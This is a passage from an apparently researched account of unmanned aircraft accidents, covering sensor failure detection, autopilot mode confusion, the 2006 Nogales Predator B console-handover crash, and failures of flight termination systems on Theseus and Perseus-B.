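A method that needed fewer sensors had existed for 16 years. Deckert, Desai and colleagues developed it for a NASA jet with electronic flight controls (*Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification for the NASA F-8 DFBW*, 1978). The jet carried two of each sensor. If the two disagreed, the computer compared each with what other kinds of sensor implied. For example, a separate sensor measures how fast the nose is rotating, and adding up its readings over time gives the change in pitch.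 If the vertical gyro shows the nose rising by 10 degrees when the rotation sensor has recorded almost no movement, either the gyro or the rotation sensor is wrong.

Because a single odd reading could be noise, the method kept a running score of how well the readings fitted two possibilities, a healthy sensor and a sensor with a false offset of a given size. The computer decided between them only when the score crossed a threshold. Deckert and colleagues tested the method in a simulator, including in heavy turbulence, and then on data from a real flight to which they had added artificial failures, such as a false pitch reading from an attitude gyro.

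The tests looked mainly for steady offsets, but the gyro on Perseus-A was erratic. The researchers argued that a method designed to find offsets would also find most other failures. It would be harder to use with a single gyro, because there would be no second gyro to compare it with for the first sign of a fault. The abstract of Deckert's report describes the extension to a single sensor as easy, which may be optimistic. Still, the Perseus-A autopilot already used both pitch and pitch rate, so the aircraft had the basic measurements for a comparison.

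After detecting the failure and rejecting the gyro, the autopilot would have needed another safe way to fly, using its remaining measurements or an estimate of pitch calculated from them. Aurora would have had to design and test that fallback before relying on it at 34,000 feet. With a tested fallback, I expect an automatic check would have had the best chance of preventing the breakup, because it could have acted during the early oscillations even if no one in the trailer noticed them.

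The investigation board emphasized sensor failures in its recommendations. Aviation Week & Space Technology reported from the preliminary findings that the board would ask for better ways to detect these failures in flight, and the final recommendations included a real-time method. The board also wanted Aurora to improve the autopilot so that it could not take the aircraft past its limits. As the invented example suggests, limits on the autopilot would not have corrected the false pitch reading, but they might have kept the loads low enough for the wing to survive.

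The board also said that Perseus aircraft should not fly again until Aurora had resolved the gyro failure and passed a flight readiness review. It called for an inspection of every flight-qualified vertical gyro and suggested buying gyros qualified for use above 40,000 feet, which was less than half the altitude for which Aurora had designed the aircraft.

The board recommended moving the ground control station's critical displays to where the pilots normally looked. It also asked for carefully prepared emergency procedures that the whole team would practise together. Aurora maintained that the basic design of Perseus-A was sound, but agreed that the gyro needed upgrading and proposed a study of how other subsystems might fail.

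These changes were never proven on Perseus-A. The surviving aircraft went into storage after the accident, according to NASA's *Perseus Photo Collection Contact Sheet*, and research flights continued with a different model, Perseus-B. Some of the most relevant improvements were added to Perseus-B only after its 1998 flights. NASA's *Perseus B* (1999) lists a ring laser gyro, which measures rotation with light, in place of a mechanical gyro with a spinning wheel. New software could automatically detect and compensate for the failure of any flight sensor. An unrelated electrical fault brought the upgraded aircraft down in October 1999, leaving little time to show whether the software helped.

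## How did crews lose track of what the autopilot was doing?

Perseus-A's flight director did not find out in time that a colleague had turned an autopilot back on. Other crews lost unmanned aircraft in a similar way even when the sensors were working. They flew based on a mistaken belief about whether an automatic function was on, an error that human factors researchers call mode confusion.

Crews lost track of what the autopilot was doing because the same control can have different effects in different modes. For example, closing the throttle slows an aircraft down if the computer is keeping it level, but makes it descend if the computer is keeping the airspeed constant by raising and lowering the nose. Both responses are correct for their mode, so neither would set off a fault warning. A pilot who is wrong about the mode may find out only by noticing the aircraft do something unexpected.

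### The Hunter with its autopilot off

Williams describes an Army Hunter crash that began when a maintenance worker switched off the autopilot during routine work and forgot to switch it back on before the aircraft returned to service. The takeoff seemed normal because the external pilot flew it without the autopilot. The internal pilot in the ground control station then took over, expecting the autopilot to follow his knob settings. He did not notice that the Hunter was descending and could not recover it before it crashed.

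No display showed the crew whether the autopilot was on. The internal pilot could presumably still have read the altitude, since Williams writes that the pilot failed to notice the descent, not that he couldn't see it. But someone who has just set an altitude has less reason to keep checking it. A status light would have directly contradicted his assumption that the autopilot was on. He could also have tested the autopilot by turning the heading knob and watching for a turn, much as the DASH manual instructed controllers to test a doubtful radar echo.

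An interlock that blocked the handover until the autopilot was on might have worked better than a light, because nobody would have had to look at it. It would have needed an exception for emergencies, such as an autopilot failure while the aircraft was out of the external pilot's sight.

This kind of accident was rare on the Hunter. Williams found human factors problems in 15 Hunter accidents and attributed seven to landing errors by external pilots, but only this one to display design.

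### Airspeed hold near the ground

On 24 November 2004 a Predator's navigation system malfunctioned during a check flight in the region of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. The pilot decided to land immediately but missed the checklist step for switching off airspeed hold, an automatic function, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway. The investigators blamed pilot error, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-1L Predator accident report released* (2005). They called the navigation fault a distraction that did not prevent a safe landing.

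Airspeed hold probably brought the aircraft down early because the Predator's autopilot controlled speed by raising or lowering the nose. Near the runway, a pilot normally reduces power and lets the aircraft slow down while raising the nose to soften the descent. With airspeed hold on, the autopilot would lower the nose to keep the speed up, making the descent steeper. The pilot may have believed that the hold was off or may not have thought about it, and the main flight display gave no reminder that it was on.

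The loss of a Predator on 8 March 2016 shows more clearly what airspeed hold could do at low power. The crew was climbing with airspeed hold and heading hold on when the controls they were using locked up and the radio link dropped. A software fault that could follow a particular sequence of selections on the head-up display had locked the controls. The link came back when the crew switched to the station's second set of controls, but about five seconds later the half of the link that carried information from the aircraft failed again.

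The crew thought they had lost the link in both directions, in which case the Predator would have been flying its emergency route by itself. But they were still controlling it without knowing, because it was receiving commands from the second set of controls, where the throttle was at idle and airspeed hold was on. With too little power to maintain both speed and altitude, the aircraft descended until it hit the ground.

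The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) found that the crew had no sign they could reasonably have noticed that their commands were still getting through. The emergency checklists for a lost link and for locked controls were unclear. An instructor pilot had unexpectedly joined the crew, which added to the confusion.

Air Combat Command's public announcement, *MQ-1B Accident Investigation Released*, accurately attributed the crash to a lost link and the crew's "misperception of the aircraft's flight control settings", but it omitted the full report's explanation of why the misperception was reasonable. Short announcements are the main public source for several other Predator crashes, and their findings of "pilot error" may leave out similar explanations.

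### Four criticisms of the Predator autopilot

Williams summarises four problems with the Predator's autopilot that Air Force Major Anthony Tvaryanas had identified by 2004 after reviewing the service's accidents with unmanned aircraft.

The head-up display, where a pilot would naturally be looking during a landing, did not show the autopilot's status. The pilot had to look elsewhere to check it, and a pilot who was sure that airspeed hold was off had no reason to do so. Tvaryanas also complained that the head-down display, a separate screen for menus and system data, buried information under too many levels of pages.

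The pilot could not override the autopilot with the flight controls. Pilots of ordinary aircraft can often disconnect an autopilot with a button on the stick or control wheel, but the Predator's pilot had to go through four menus, which took about seven seconds. At its cruising speed of 70 knots, the aircraft covered more than 800 feet in that time. If it was descending at 600 feet per minute, it also lost 70 feet. That loss would hardly matter at 20,000 feet, but if the pilot discovered the problem just before touchdown, the aircraft could hit the ground before the pilot finished with the menus. The pilot also needed time beyond the seven seconds to realise that the autopilot was responsible.

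Tvaryanas also criticised the autopilot for not fully accounting for the aircraft's limits. It could command extreme manoeuvres that might overstress the airframe. In an emergency, a pilot might request a new heading and expect the autopilot to reach it safely. If the autopilot banked too steeply, the pilot would face a second emergency.

A steep bank can cause an accelerated stall like Perseus-A's. In a bank, some of the lift pulls the aircraft sideways, so the wings must produce more of it to keep the aircraft from descending. This raises the stall speed:

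stall speed in a level turn = stall speed with wings level ÷ √cos(bank angle)

For an invented aircraft that stalls at 55 knots with its wings level, the formula gives these figures:

| Bank angle | Lift needed, as a multiple of weight | Stall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 | 55 knots |
| 40° | 1.3 | 63 knots |
| 60° | 2.0 | 78 knots |

At 70 knots, this aircraft could make a level turn at 40 degrees of bank but would stall in one at 60 degrees. If one wing stalled before the other, the aircraft could go into a spin.

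A Predator had a similar accident at Kandahar, Afghanistan, on 2 November 2008, when its pilot commanded an aggressive turn to avoid a no-fly zone and the aircraft spun and crashed. Air Combat Command blamed the pilot but listed several contributing factors, including a strong crosswind and a Hellfire missile that made the left wing heavy. The autopilot had also failed to limit the turn to 40 degrees of bank, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Predator Downed by Pilot Error*. A limit would have removed one cause of the spin, though it might not have saved an aircraft that was already unbalanced. The crash came four years after Tvaryanas's review, which suggests that the Air Force had not fully fixed the problem.

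His last criticism was that the Predator's autopilot controlled airspeed with pitch instead of power, which did not follow Air Force standards. A pilot used to those standards would expect the autopilot to add power when airspeed fell. Instead, it lowered the nose, trading altitude for speed. A pilot watching only the airspeed would see it return to normal and might miss the descent.

There is a good argument for using pitch to control speed. If an engine fails, throttle cannot restore the speed, but lowering the nose keeps the aircraft from stalling. The hypothetical aircraft described earlier, which slowed towards a stall in altitude hold as its engine lost power, would have been safer with the Predator's method, at least until it ran out of altitude. The method became dangerous when pilots expected a different one, had no indication of the mode in front of them, and were close to the ground.

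### When the crew switched off the wrong thing

Pilots also got into trouble by turning automation off. A stability augmentation system senses unwanted movements and continually makes small corrections to the controls. It does not choose where the aircraft goes, so a crew can easily forget how much it is doing.

In Iraq, a Predator pilot flew at a speed that made the aircraft lose altitude rapidly and drop 2,000 feet below its required clearance altitude, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The pilot thought the controls were malfunctioning and turned off stability augmentation in pitch and roll. The Predator went into a steep dive, which broke its satellite link, and the pilot could not regain control. Investigators blamed the decision to turn off the system, according to Air Combat Command.

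Strictly speaking, this was a misdiagnosis rather than mode confusion, because the pilot turned the system off deliberately. But the two errors have similar causes. The pilot could see that the aircraft was descending but misunderstood why. Turning off the suspect system would have been sensible if it had caused the descent, but in this case doing so removed the corrections keeping the aircraft under control.

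On 9 December 2010, a Predator crew used the wrong switch and disabled stability augmentation. Turning it back on did not undo the error, because the system treated the aircraft's attitude at that moment as the one the crew wanted.

An invented example shows how easily a pilot could misunderstand what the autopilot was doing. An aircraft is flying level when its pilot accidentally turns the autopilot off. By the time the pilot notices, the nose is 15 degrees below the horizon and the left wing has dropped 30 degrees. The pilot turns the autopilot back on and expects it to level the aircraft, but it works to maintain the dive and bank instead. A light showing that the autopilot was on would be accurate, but it would encourage the pilot to wait for a recovery that was not coming. The display would also have to show the attitude the autopilot was set to hold.

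Hold modes can also mask an unrelated mistake until someone turns them off. On 5 December 2012, the crew of an MQ-9, the larger Predator model, turned off altitude hold over Nevada and exposed an incorrectly set up throttle. They did not recognise that the engine was producing reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft, and the MQ-9 stalled, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash. It is useful to be able to disconnect the automation quickly, but the pilot must then be ready for any problem it was masking.

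Some commands should not have been available in flight. In September 2000, a Predator pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's working memory during flight. Williams thought it notable that this was possible and took it as a sign that the software had developed haphazardly. Tvaryanas's review found that the menus neither protected critical commands nor made them stand out.

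Williams classed the accident as a procedural error because the pilot had selected the wrong command, but it could equally be called a missing interlock. Clearing the memory may be useful for maintenance on the ground, but there is no obvious reason for a pilot to do it in the air. The software could have blocked the command in flight. A message asking the pilot to confirm would have been a weaker protection, since people who often see such messages tend to accept them without reading them.

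Pilots could make similar mistakes with the keyboard. Williams cites a 2004 account by Hoffman of a sequence of function keys that controlled the Predator's lights and was almost the same as one that cut off the engine. What a function key does depends on which menu is open, so a pilot who has lost track of the menu can enter the wrong command. This is also mode confusion, but about the keyboard's mode rather than the autopilot's. More training might make the mistake less common, but moving the engine command to a separate, guarded switch would make it much harder to commit.

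### Did the switch destroy Theseus?

The loss of Theseus on 12 November 1996 shows why not every crash should be blamed on the last mistake at the controls. Theseus, a large research aircraft that Aurora built after Perseus-A, is one of Merlin's case studies. An operator turned a switch too far and disconnected the autopilot, and then the wing failed. From those facts alone, Theseus appears to be another aircraft lost to a badly designed control.

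But the wing failed at loads within its design limits. Designers decide how much load an aircraft should be able to take in service, then make the structure stronger than that. Losing the autopilot may well have disturbed the flight enough to increase the load on the wing, but the wing should still have survived, so the investigators called the slip a trigger and not the cause.

The distinction matters for deciding what to fix. A better switch might have saved Theseus that day, but the weak wing could still have broken in a gust or an ordinary manoeuvre on a later flight. Strengthening the wing would have protected the aircraft in all of these cases. The switch still needed attention, because an operator should not be able to disconnect an autopilot by turning a knob one position too far. Theseus also shows that the obvious remedy for the Predator's four menus, a control that disconnects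 the autopilot instantly, needs some protection against accidental use, such as a guard or a distinctive shape.

By contrast, when a Predator landed short in 2004, no part of the aircraft broke under a load it should have withstood, and the navigation fault did not prevent a safe landing. Leaving airspeed hold on was therefore a major cause of the accident, not just its trigger. The pilot missed a checklist item, and the autopilot the Air Force had given its pilots made the omission hard to see and slow to correct.

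## What went wrong when control passed from one station to another?

Operators often transferred control of an unmanned aircraft during a flight. An external pilot might hand over to an internal one, or one ground control station to another with better radio coverage. Some stations also had two sets of controls, so that a pilot could change seats if one set failed. The receiving station starts sending its own settings as soon as it takes control, so a switch that had no effect a moment earlier can become a command to the aircraft.

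Williams reports that in January 2002, a Predator crew handing the aircraft to another ground control station carried out the checklist steps in the wrong order and turned off both the engine and stability augmentation. The Predator dived immediately and crashed. In a Hunter training accident, an external pilot took over without finishing the checks on his control box and missed a switch in the wrong position. A Shadow crashed when its new station sent it an engine-stop command meant for another aircraft. Williams found that in most accidents of this kind, the crew taking over did not know how the system was set.

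The best documented case is the crash of a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. According to Werfelman (2007), in *Reining in the UAs*, it was the first unmanned aircraft crash that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency for transport accidents, had investigated. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the aircraft and used it to watch the Mexican border. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew and maintained it under contract.

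### One lever with two jobs

The ground control station, at an Army airfield in Sierra Vista, had two nearly identical consoles side by side. The pilot normally flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent ran the aircraft's camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could fly from the camera console instead.

Each console had a condition lever, which did different things depending on the console's job. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives these functions:

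| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind, with the engine off | Narrows the iris |

In flight, the pilot's lever had to be forward to keep the engine running, while the camera operator's was usually in the middle. A pilot who switched to the camera operator's console without moving its lever forward would stop the engine.

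The only protection was a five-item checklist. The items were to turn on stability augmentation, set the ignition to "hot", and match the condition, speed and power levers to those on the console that had been flying the aircraft. The checklist also called for pilots in both seats, ready to switch back.

### What happened after the console froze?

The pilot began his second shift of the night at 3:00 am. Soon afterwards a screen on his console went blank, then came back with frozen data, a fault the crew called a lockup. The aircraft was still flying normally. Its altitude, heading and airspeed holds were on, so it would probably have kept flying safely for some time.

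A technician in the station advised the pilot to switch to the camera console. The pilot used his mobile phone to call his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp. The Border Patrol agent gave up his seat and left the station. The pilot said he checked the ignition and the stability augmentation, the first two items on the checklist, but he did not consult the checklist or match the levers. He told investigators he had been in a hurry.

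Control passed to the camera console at 3:32:57 while its lever was in the middle position, and the fuel valve closed. An engine-failure warning appeared four seconds later. The crew received data from the aircraft until 3:35:03, so they had about two minutes to find the problem.

The engine warning was easy to miss. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, the NTSB explained that the pilot's head-up display normally showed engine data, which turned red when something was wrong. The camera console did not normally show those data because a camera operator had no use for them, and the pilot said they were missing after he switched to it. The warning was on a lower screen among several other highlighted warnings that were not ordered by priority.

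A warning also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault. The technician heard it and thought the aircraft had lost its satellite link. He may have been right, because the aircraft turned that link off to save power after the engine stopped. But the lost link gave him a plausible reason not to look for another fault.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing altitude but did not know why. According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had locked up too. It had not, but he had no easy way to check because the head-up display was blank and the map display did not readily show whether the aircraft was responding to his controls. Each console had also locked up before. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

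The crew then cut the radio link so that the aircraft would fly its lost-link profile. The pilot described this as his decision, while the technician said he had told the pilot to do it. The camera console was working, and cutting the link removed the crew's only means of reopening the fuel valve. Cutting it would have been sensible if both consoles had been frozen.

The instructor arrived shortly afterwards and saw that the console's controls were in the wrong positions. He tried to regain contact from this station and from a mobile station nearby. By then the aircraft was too low for a direct radio signal to reach it. It hit a desert hillside at about 3:50 am, within 100 yards of a house, but injured no one.

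### Why did the automatic protections not help?

The crew loads the lost-link profile into the aircraft before a flight, as a set of positions and altitudes, and can change it during the flight. The profile gives the crew time to restore contact and allows air traffic controllers to predict where the aircraft will go.

On this Predator B, the lost-link profile began with a turn to a preset heading and a 51-second climb at full power. The aircraft then flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away at a preset altitude. It began the rest of the route once it had reached both the point and the altitude, or after 30 minutes. It could not land by itself, so if the crew never restored the link, it would fly the route until it ran out of fuel.

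The profile could keep an aircraft flying for hours if the engine was running. On 14 January 2005, both control stations for a Predator in Southwest Asia malfunctioned, and the crew restarted them but never regained the link, according to Air Combat Command's *Predator accident report released* (2005). The problem began about eight and a half hours into the mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Report loss of control caused Predator crash* adds that the aircraft crashed about 21 hours into the flight, when its fuel ran out. At Nogales, the crew had already stopped the engine when they cut the link, so the aircraft could only glide as it started to follow its profile.

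The crew also misunderstood what the profile would do. The pilot expected a climb to 15,000 feet, but another pilot had set the altitude to 9,000 feet while preparing the flight, and nobody had increased it when the aircraft moved to its patrol area. An aircraft already above 9,000 feet would skip the initial climb. Even with a working engine, the aircraft would have headed for an altitude well below its reserved airspace of 14,000 to 16,000 feet.

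The altitude setting probably made little difference to the crash, because the aircraft had no engine power and could not have held any altitude. The NTSB argued that a higher setting would have kept it up longer and improved the chance of regaining contact, but that would be true only of an aircraft under power. The setting shows that the crew was relying on an automatic procedure without knowing what it would do.

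The profiles were also poorly planned. A contractor had chosen the positions using a satellite-image website, where some images were one to three years old. CBP checked the positions on the same site. Neither used another method to confirm that the route avoided populated areas, and the profile did not include a safe place to crash.

#### Saving the battery

After the engine stopped, the aircraft ran on its battery and shut down some equipment to save power, including the satellite link and the transponder, which tells air traffic controllers an aircraft's identity and altitude. Controllers therefore lost this information just as the aircraft was gliding out of its reserved airspace at night. They expected it to fly its usual lost-link route at 15,000 feet. A controller closed the airspace below that altitude, but neither the controllers nor the pilot declared an emergency.

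Keeping the satellite link on would not have been enough to save the aircraft. Through that link, a pilot could adjust only the autopilot's hold modes, none of which could open the fuel valve. An unrepaired fault had also disabled satellite control from the camera console.

#### The restart system

The aircraft could restart its engine automatically under some conditions. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2008) focused on one weakness of this system, which they called a single-point failure. The automatic ignition worked only if the satellite link was on, but the aircraft turned off the link to save power when the engine stopped. An engine failure could therefore disable the system meant to correct it.

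The NTSB brief confirms that the ignition depended on the satellite link, but adds that a restart also depended on the position of the condition lever. The system normally attempted a restart when the propeller slowed below 1,488 revolutions per minute, provided that the lever was in its normal running range. With the lever in the middle, the fuel valve stayed closed and the engine could not restart.

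Fixing the flaw that the MIT group identified would not have saved this aircraft, because there would have been no fuel to ignite. The fix could have helped after a different failure, such as an engine stopping while the lever was still forward.

The aircraft was not programmed to reopen the fuel valve by itself. That design is defensible, since a pilot may close the valve on purpose, for example because of a fire. But after the crew cut the link at Nogales, nobody could correct a mistaken command, and the valve stayed closed until the aircraft crashed.

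### How had earlier safeguards failed?

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences against accidents, such as training, supervision and checklists, to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are weaknesses in that defence, and an accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Some holes are active failures, such as a pilot's mistake just before the crash. Others are latent failures, such as a confusing control or a gap in training, which may exist for years before they do harm.

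The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns this idea into a method for sorting the causes of an accident. It uses Reason's four levels and divides each into more specific categories. Carrigan and colleagues applied it to Nogales, with results that included these:

| Level | Examples at Nogales |
|---|---|
| Organisational influences | No simulator; weak oversight of maintenance and pilot approval; too little reliability analysis |
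| Unsafe supervision | No instructor in the station |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The lever's design; frozen displays; the restart system's dependence on the satellite link |
| Unsafe acts | Changing consoles without the checklist or a second pilot |

CBP and General Atomics had come to accept the lockups instead of treating them as a warning. A log in the station recorded 16 between 12 December 2005 and the accident. According to the NTSB letter, nine occurred in the last three months, including two on the day of the flight. Staff usually turned the system off and on again without finding the cause.

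Before the last takeoff, a technician could not connect the pilot's console to the aircraft. On the manufacturer's advice, he swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles, and both then worked. The NTSB objected that a swap could move a fault to the backup console. The pilot's console later locked up again with the other console's card in it, which suggests that the original card was not the cause. Investigators could not reproduce the lockups.

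Johnson and Shea (2008), in *The Hidden Human Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, saw the swap as part of a culture of workarounds, in which staff found ways to keep flying with faulty equipment. They suggested that an independent regulator might have intervened sooner. CBP largely regulated its own flights because the FAA had limited authority over government aircraft.

The pilot was also poorly prepared for this emergency. He had 519 hours on the original Predator, whose consoles had no condition lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. Carrigan and colleagues note that he had missed 5 of the 32 required training events. Two of the five covered handovers, and his records showed no specific training in changing consoles. There was no Predator B simulator, so he could practise a lockup only on a real aircraft.

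He had experience on the older Predator, and Merlin suggests that under stress he may have fallen back on that aircraft's procedure. This may explain why he remembered the first two checklist items and forgot the lever, but it does not explain why he also left the speed and power levers unmatched.

The pilot did not have full approval to fly the Predator B. A CBP employee who was still learning to approve pilots had given verbal permission, on the condition that an instructor was present in the station. The instructor was in the hangar. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force representative responsible for approvals refused to approve the pilot because his training was incomplete.

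The instructor's absence may have been decisive. He recognised the problem soon after he walked in, although he was taking a fresh look and already knew that something had gone badly wrong. Had he been present earlier, he might have insisted on the checklist, and he would have had a good chance of spotting the lever during the two minutes before the crew cut the link.

### Was the pilot or the design to blame?

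The NTSB named two probable causes: the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the lack of an instructor in the station. It listed the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's maintenance and CBP's weak oversight as contributing factors. Carrigan and colleagues thought this put too much weight on the last people to make a mistake. They argued that the errors probably resulted from faulty design and poor management.

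The case against the pilot is strong. The checklist was at the console, and following its third item would have prevented the engine failure. The aircraft was not in immediate danger when he changed consoles, so he had time to read five lines. The technician could have helped, but the pilot did not ask. David Gasho, who directed CBP's air operations at the airfield, said the pilot had "panicked" and would have done better to leave the aircraft alone. Gasho had an interest in blaming a contractor's pilot for an accident in his own programme, but he was probably right about the first few minutes. Even if the pilot had cut the link from the frozen console, the engine would have kept running.

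The best evidence against the design is that the same fault had already affected another crew. In July 2004 the Coast Guard was testing an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, when one of its two consoles malfunctioned. While the crew was switching to the other console, the aircraft entered its lost-link mode. The crew restored the link, but the engine stopped as the second console took over, because that console's fuel control was in the wrong position.

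Williams learned of the Altair incident from an informant, and the NTSB later confirmed the main facts. The Altair pilot used a checklist to restart the engine and climbed back to the original altitude, which suggests that a better response could have saved the aircraft at Nogales. But two crews had made the same mistake within 21 months, so the problem went beyond one careless pilot. Another crew made a similar lever error in 2020.

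The MIT group and the NTSB disagree less than the group's paper suggests. Carrigan and colleagues compared their findings mainly with the NTSB's accident report, which emphasises the pilot. But in its letter to CBP, the NTSB said that giving one lever two functions could create an unsafe condition, and criticised the lack of a systematic safety assessment. Of its 17 recommendations to CBP, five were for changes to the aircraft or its controls and only two were for pilot training.

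The wording of the probable cause still matters because it is the part people are most likely to repeat. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, had already attributed the crash to "operator error" based on the NTSB's preliminary information. That phrase leaves out the lever's two functions and the missing engine display.

A weakness of HFACS is that it sorts problems into levels without measuring how much each one contributed. Carrigan and colleagues cited a shortage of spare parts as evidence of poor oversight, but the NTSB said the shortage was not a factor in the accident. Werfelman reports that the technician swapped the processor cards because spares were so scarce. But if the cards were not causing the lockups, a new card would not have prevented the crash.

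The MIT group also counted the Border Patrol agent's departure as an unsafe act, on the grounds that the checklist required both seats to be filled. But the checklist specified pilots, and the agent was there to run the camera. Under CBP's procedures, the technician should have acted as copilot.

### How could designers have prevented it?

An interlock could have blocked the change of consoles until the levers matched. Merlin and the MIT group both recommended this, and it would have worked even if the pilot forgot the checklist. The interlock would need to show which lever was in the wrong position, because a pilot whose console had frozen should not have to guess why the other one would not take over.

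Williams proposed a different solution in April 2006, the month of the crash. He suggested linking control stations so that the receiving station automatically took on the settings of the one giving up control, and the pilot would not have to match them by hand. This would be harder with physical levers, which would need motors to move them or software that ignored them until the pilot put them in the right place. The link would also have to avoid copying bad data from a failed console.

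Johnson and Shea pointed out that similar systems already changed their displays automatically when control moved to another position. On the Predator B, the same feature could have put the engine data in front of the pilot as soon as he took over. That would have given him a much better chance of restarting the engine, though it would not have kept the fuel valve open.

An interlock had been proposed for the Predator B by October 2007, but the NTSB could not judge whether it would work because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details. Its other recommendations to CBP included warnings ranked by urgency, a way to restart the engine without a direct radio link, a backup pilot or someone equally capable, and a transponder that keeps working after an engine failure.

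The NTSB's meeting summary, *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007), lists five more recommendations to the FAA. One was to require operators of unmanned aircraft to report, within 30 days, any incident or malfunction that affected safety. Such a rule might have alerted CBP to the Altair shutdown before the Nogales accident. Williams had published a short account of the shutdown in December 2004, but in a general review of military accidents, where a border patrol agency could easily have missed it.

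## Could operators stop an aircraft that was out of control?

After the Nogales crew cut the radio link, nobody could choose where their aircraft came down. Test ranges kept a flight termination system for emergencies like this. It works separately from the normal controls and ends the flight by stopping the engine, releasing a parachute or making the aircraft fall. A range safety officer, whose job is to protect people on the ground, usually decides when to use it.

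The system worked on Perseus-A, whose parachute lowered the fuselage after the wings had come off. In other cases the command failed or stopped an aircraft that had nothing wrong with it.

### Why does termination take two commands?

A termination system can fail by doing nothing when the officer needs it or by destroying a healthy aircraft. The FAA's *Guide to Reliability Analysis*, written for space launches, advises operators to check that no single failure can cause either outcome.

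Splitting the command in two helps protect aircraft that are working properly. An "arm" command prepares the system, and a "terminate" command then fires it. The terminate command has no effect on an unarmed system, so a single operator mistake or burst of interference should do no harm. The standard older type used three radio tones in a simple sequence, according to the NASA presentation *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011).

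Designers can also require each command to last for a minimum time, so that a stray signal is less likely to be mistaken for a command. But each condition they add could also block a genuine command that fails to meet it.

An automatic trigger needs no command from the operator. In 1983 AeroVironment tested HALSOL, a battery-powered forerunner of its solar aircraft, with a parachute that opened if the radio link failed. During one flight the batteries in the pilot's control box went dead. Merlin reports that the parachute opened and the aircraft came down undamaged on a dry lakebed. A trigger like this suits short flights over empty ground. On a long flight, a brief radio fault could open the parachute and end the mission, so later aircraft often flew a lost-link profile instead.

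### An arm command that was too short

When Theseus lost its right wing at a badly designed joint in November 1996, the range safety officer tried to release its two rocket-launched parachutes. The designers had intended the parachutes to bring the whole structure down intact even after a catastrophic failure.

Theseus would respond only to an arm signal lasting at least one second, followed by a terminate signal of the same length. According to Merlin, the arm signal stopped after 0.84 seconds. The system never armed, so it did not respond to the terminate command any of the times the officer sent it. Theseus broke up further as it fell and crashed inside Edwards Air Force Base without hurting anyone.

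The officer needed to send the arm command again, because repeating the terminate command alone could not have worked. But no signal from the aircraft showed that the first arm command had failed. Confirmation that a receiver has accepted a command must come from the aircraft, since a light on the ground can show only that the transmitter is on.

Even Aurora's president, John Langford, seems to have thought at first that the termination had worked. *Pilotless Test Plane Blown Up After It Veers Off Course* (Los Angeles Times, 1996) reported the next day, citing Langford, that operators had destroyed Theseus by remote control. The mistake is understandable, since the officer had sent the commands and the aircraft had broken up in the air.

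The investigators called operator error the only cause of the termination failure. NASA, which had supplied the radio link and activation equipment, ran its own investigation and agreed. NASA's tests on recovered parts showed that a full one-second command would have armed the system. Theseus had lost one of its termination antennas with the wing, but the remaining signal was strong enough.

The task was harder than the term "operator error" suggests. The officer relied on spoken communication to carry out the termination, and the team had neither properly documented nor followed a procedure for it. NASA's recommendations included giving the officer direct physical control of the system, a panel with timing indicators, and data from the aircraft showing whether the system had armed. Because a person in an emergency cannot reliably tell 0.84 seconds from one second, it would be safer still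 for the panel to send a full second of signal however briefly someone pressed the switch.

Aurora also wanted its flight crew to be able to activate the system. That would let a second person act if the officer could not, but it would also add another place where someone could set the system off by mistake.

### Forty minutes over Barstow

On 1 October 1999, Perseus-B had an electrical failure at about 49,000 feet, roughly two and a quarter hours into a flight from Edwards. Investigators traced the failure to a cracked solder joint on a regulator board. When NASA's range safety officer heard over the radio that the aircraft had control problems, he immediately armed the termination system. He sent the terminate command a minute later.

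The arming light went out, but the terminate light did not come on. The officer checked that the signal had been transmitted, and the data showed that the engine had stopped. But Perseus-B was still intact and descending in a slow spiral. He sent the command again several times, with no effect.

The first command had reached the aircraft. It stopped the engine and fired a rocket to pull out the parachute, but the rocket struck the throttle cable, which ran across its path, and veered backwards. The parachute bag jammed in its container. Aviation Week's *Perseus crash traced to electrical, parachute problems* gives the same two causes, an electrical fault and poor installation of equipment near the termination system.

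Engineers had designed Perseus-B to stay up for 24 hours, and it had a 71.5-foot wing, so stopping its engine did not bring it down quickly. It descended for more than 40 minutes, at an average of less than 1,200 feet per minute, and drifted out of its restricted airspace. People in the control room watched through its forward camera as it passed over a school, a park, housing and shops around Barstow, until they lost the picture. The aircraft touched down on its wheels in the westbound lanes of Interstate 40 and rolled into the median. Traffic was light, and nobody was hurt.

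#### What the officer could not tell

The terminate command also cut power to the telemetry, the stream of measurements the officer should have been able to use to monitor the termination system. If he had known about this flaw, he could have taken the loss of data as a sign that the aircraft had received the command. But the data had already dropped out many times during the flight, so he couldn't have been sure that the command had caused the loss.

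Perseus-B received the command but carried out only part of it, so the officer needed confirmation of the command's effect as well as its arrival. A sensor could have shown, for example, whether the parachute had left its container. The investigation board recommended that telemetry positively indicate every commanded function and keep working for the whole flight.

The officer did not try a backup transmitter or another control panel, and his procedures did not cover a failure of the termination system. The board recommended switching to a backup after two attempts with no sign of success. As Merlin notes, this would not have helped Perseus-B, because the parachute was jammed and a second transmitter could only have sent the same command.

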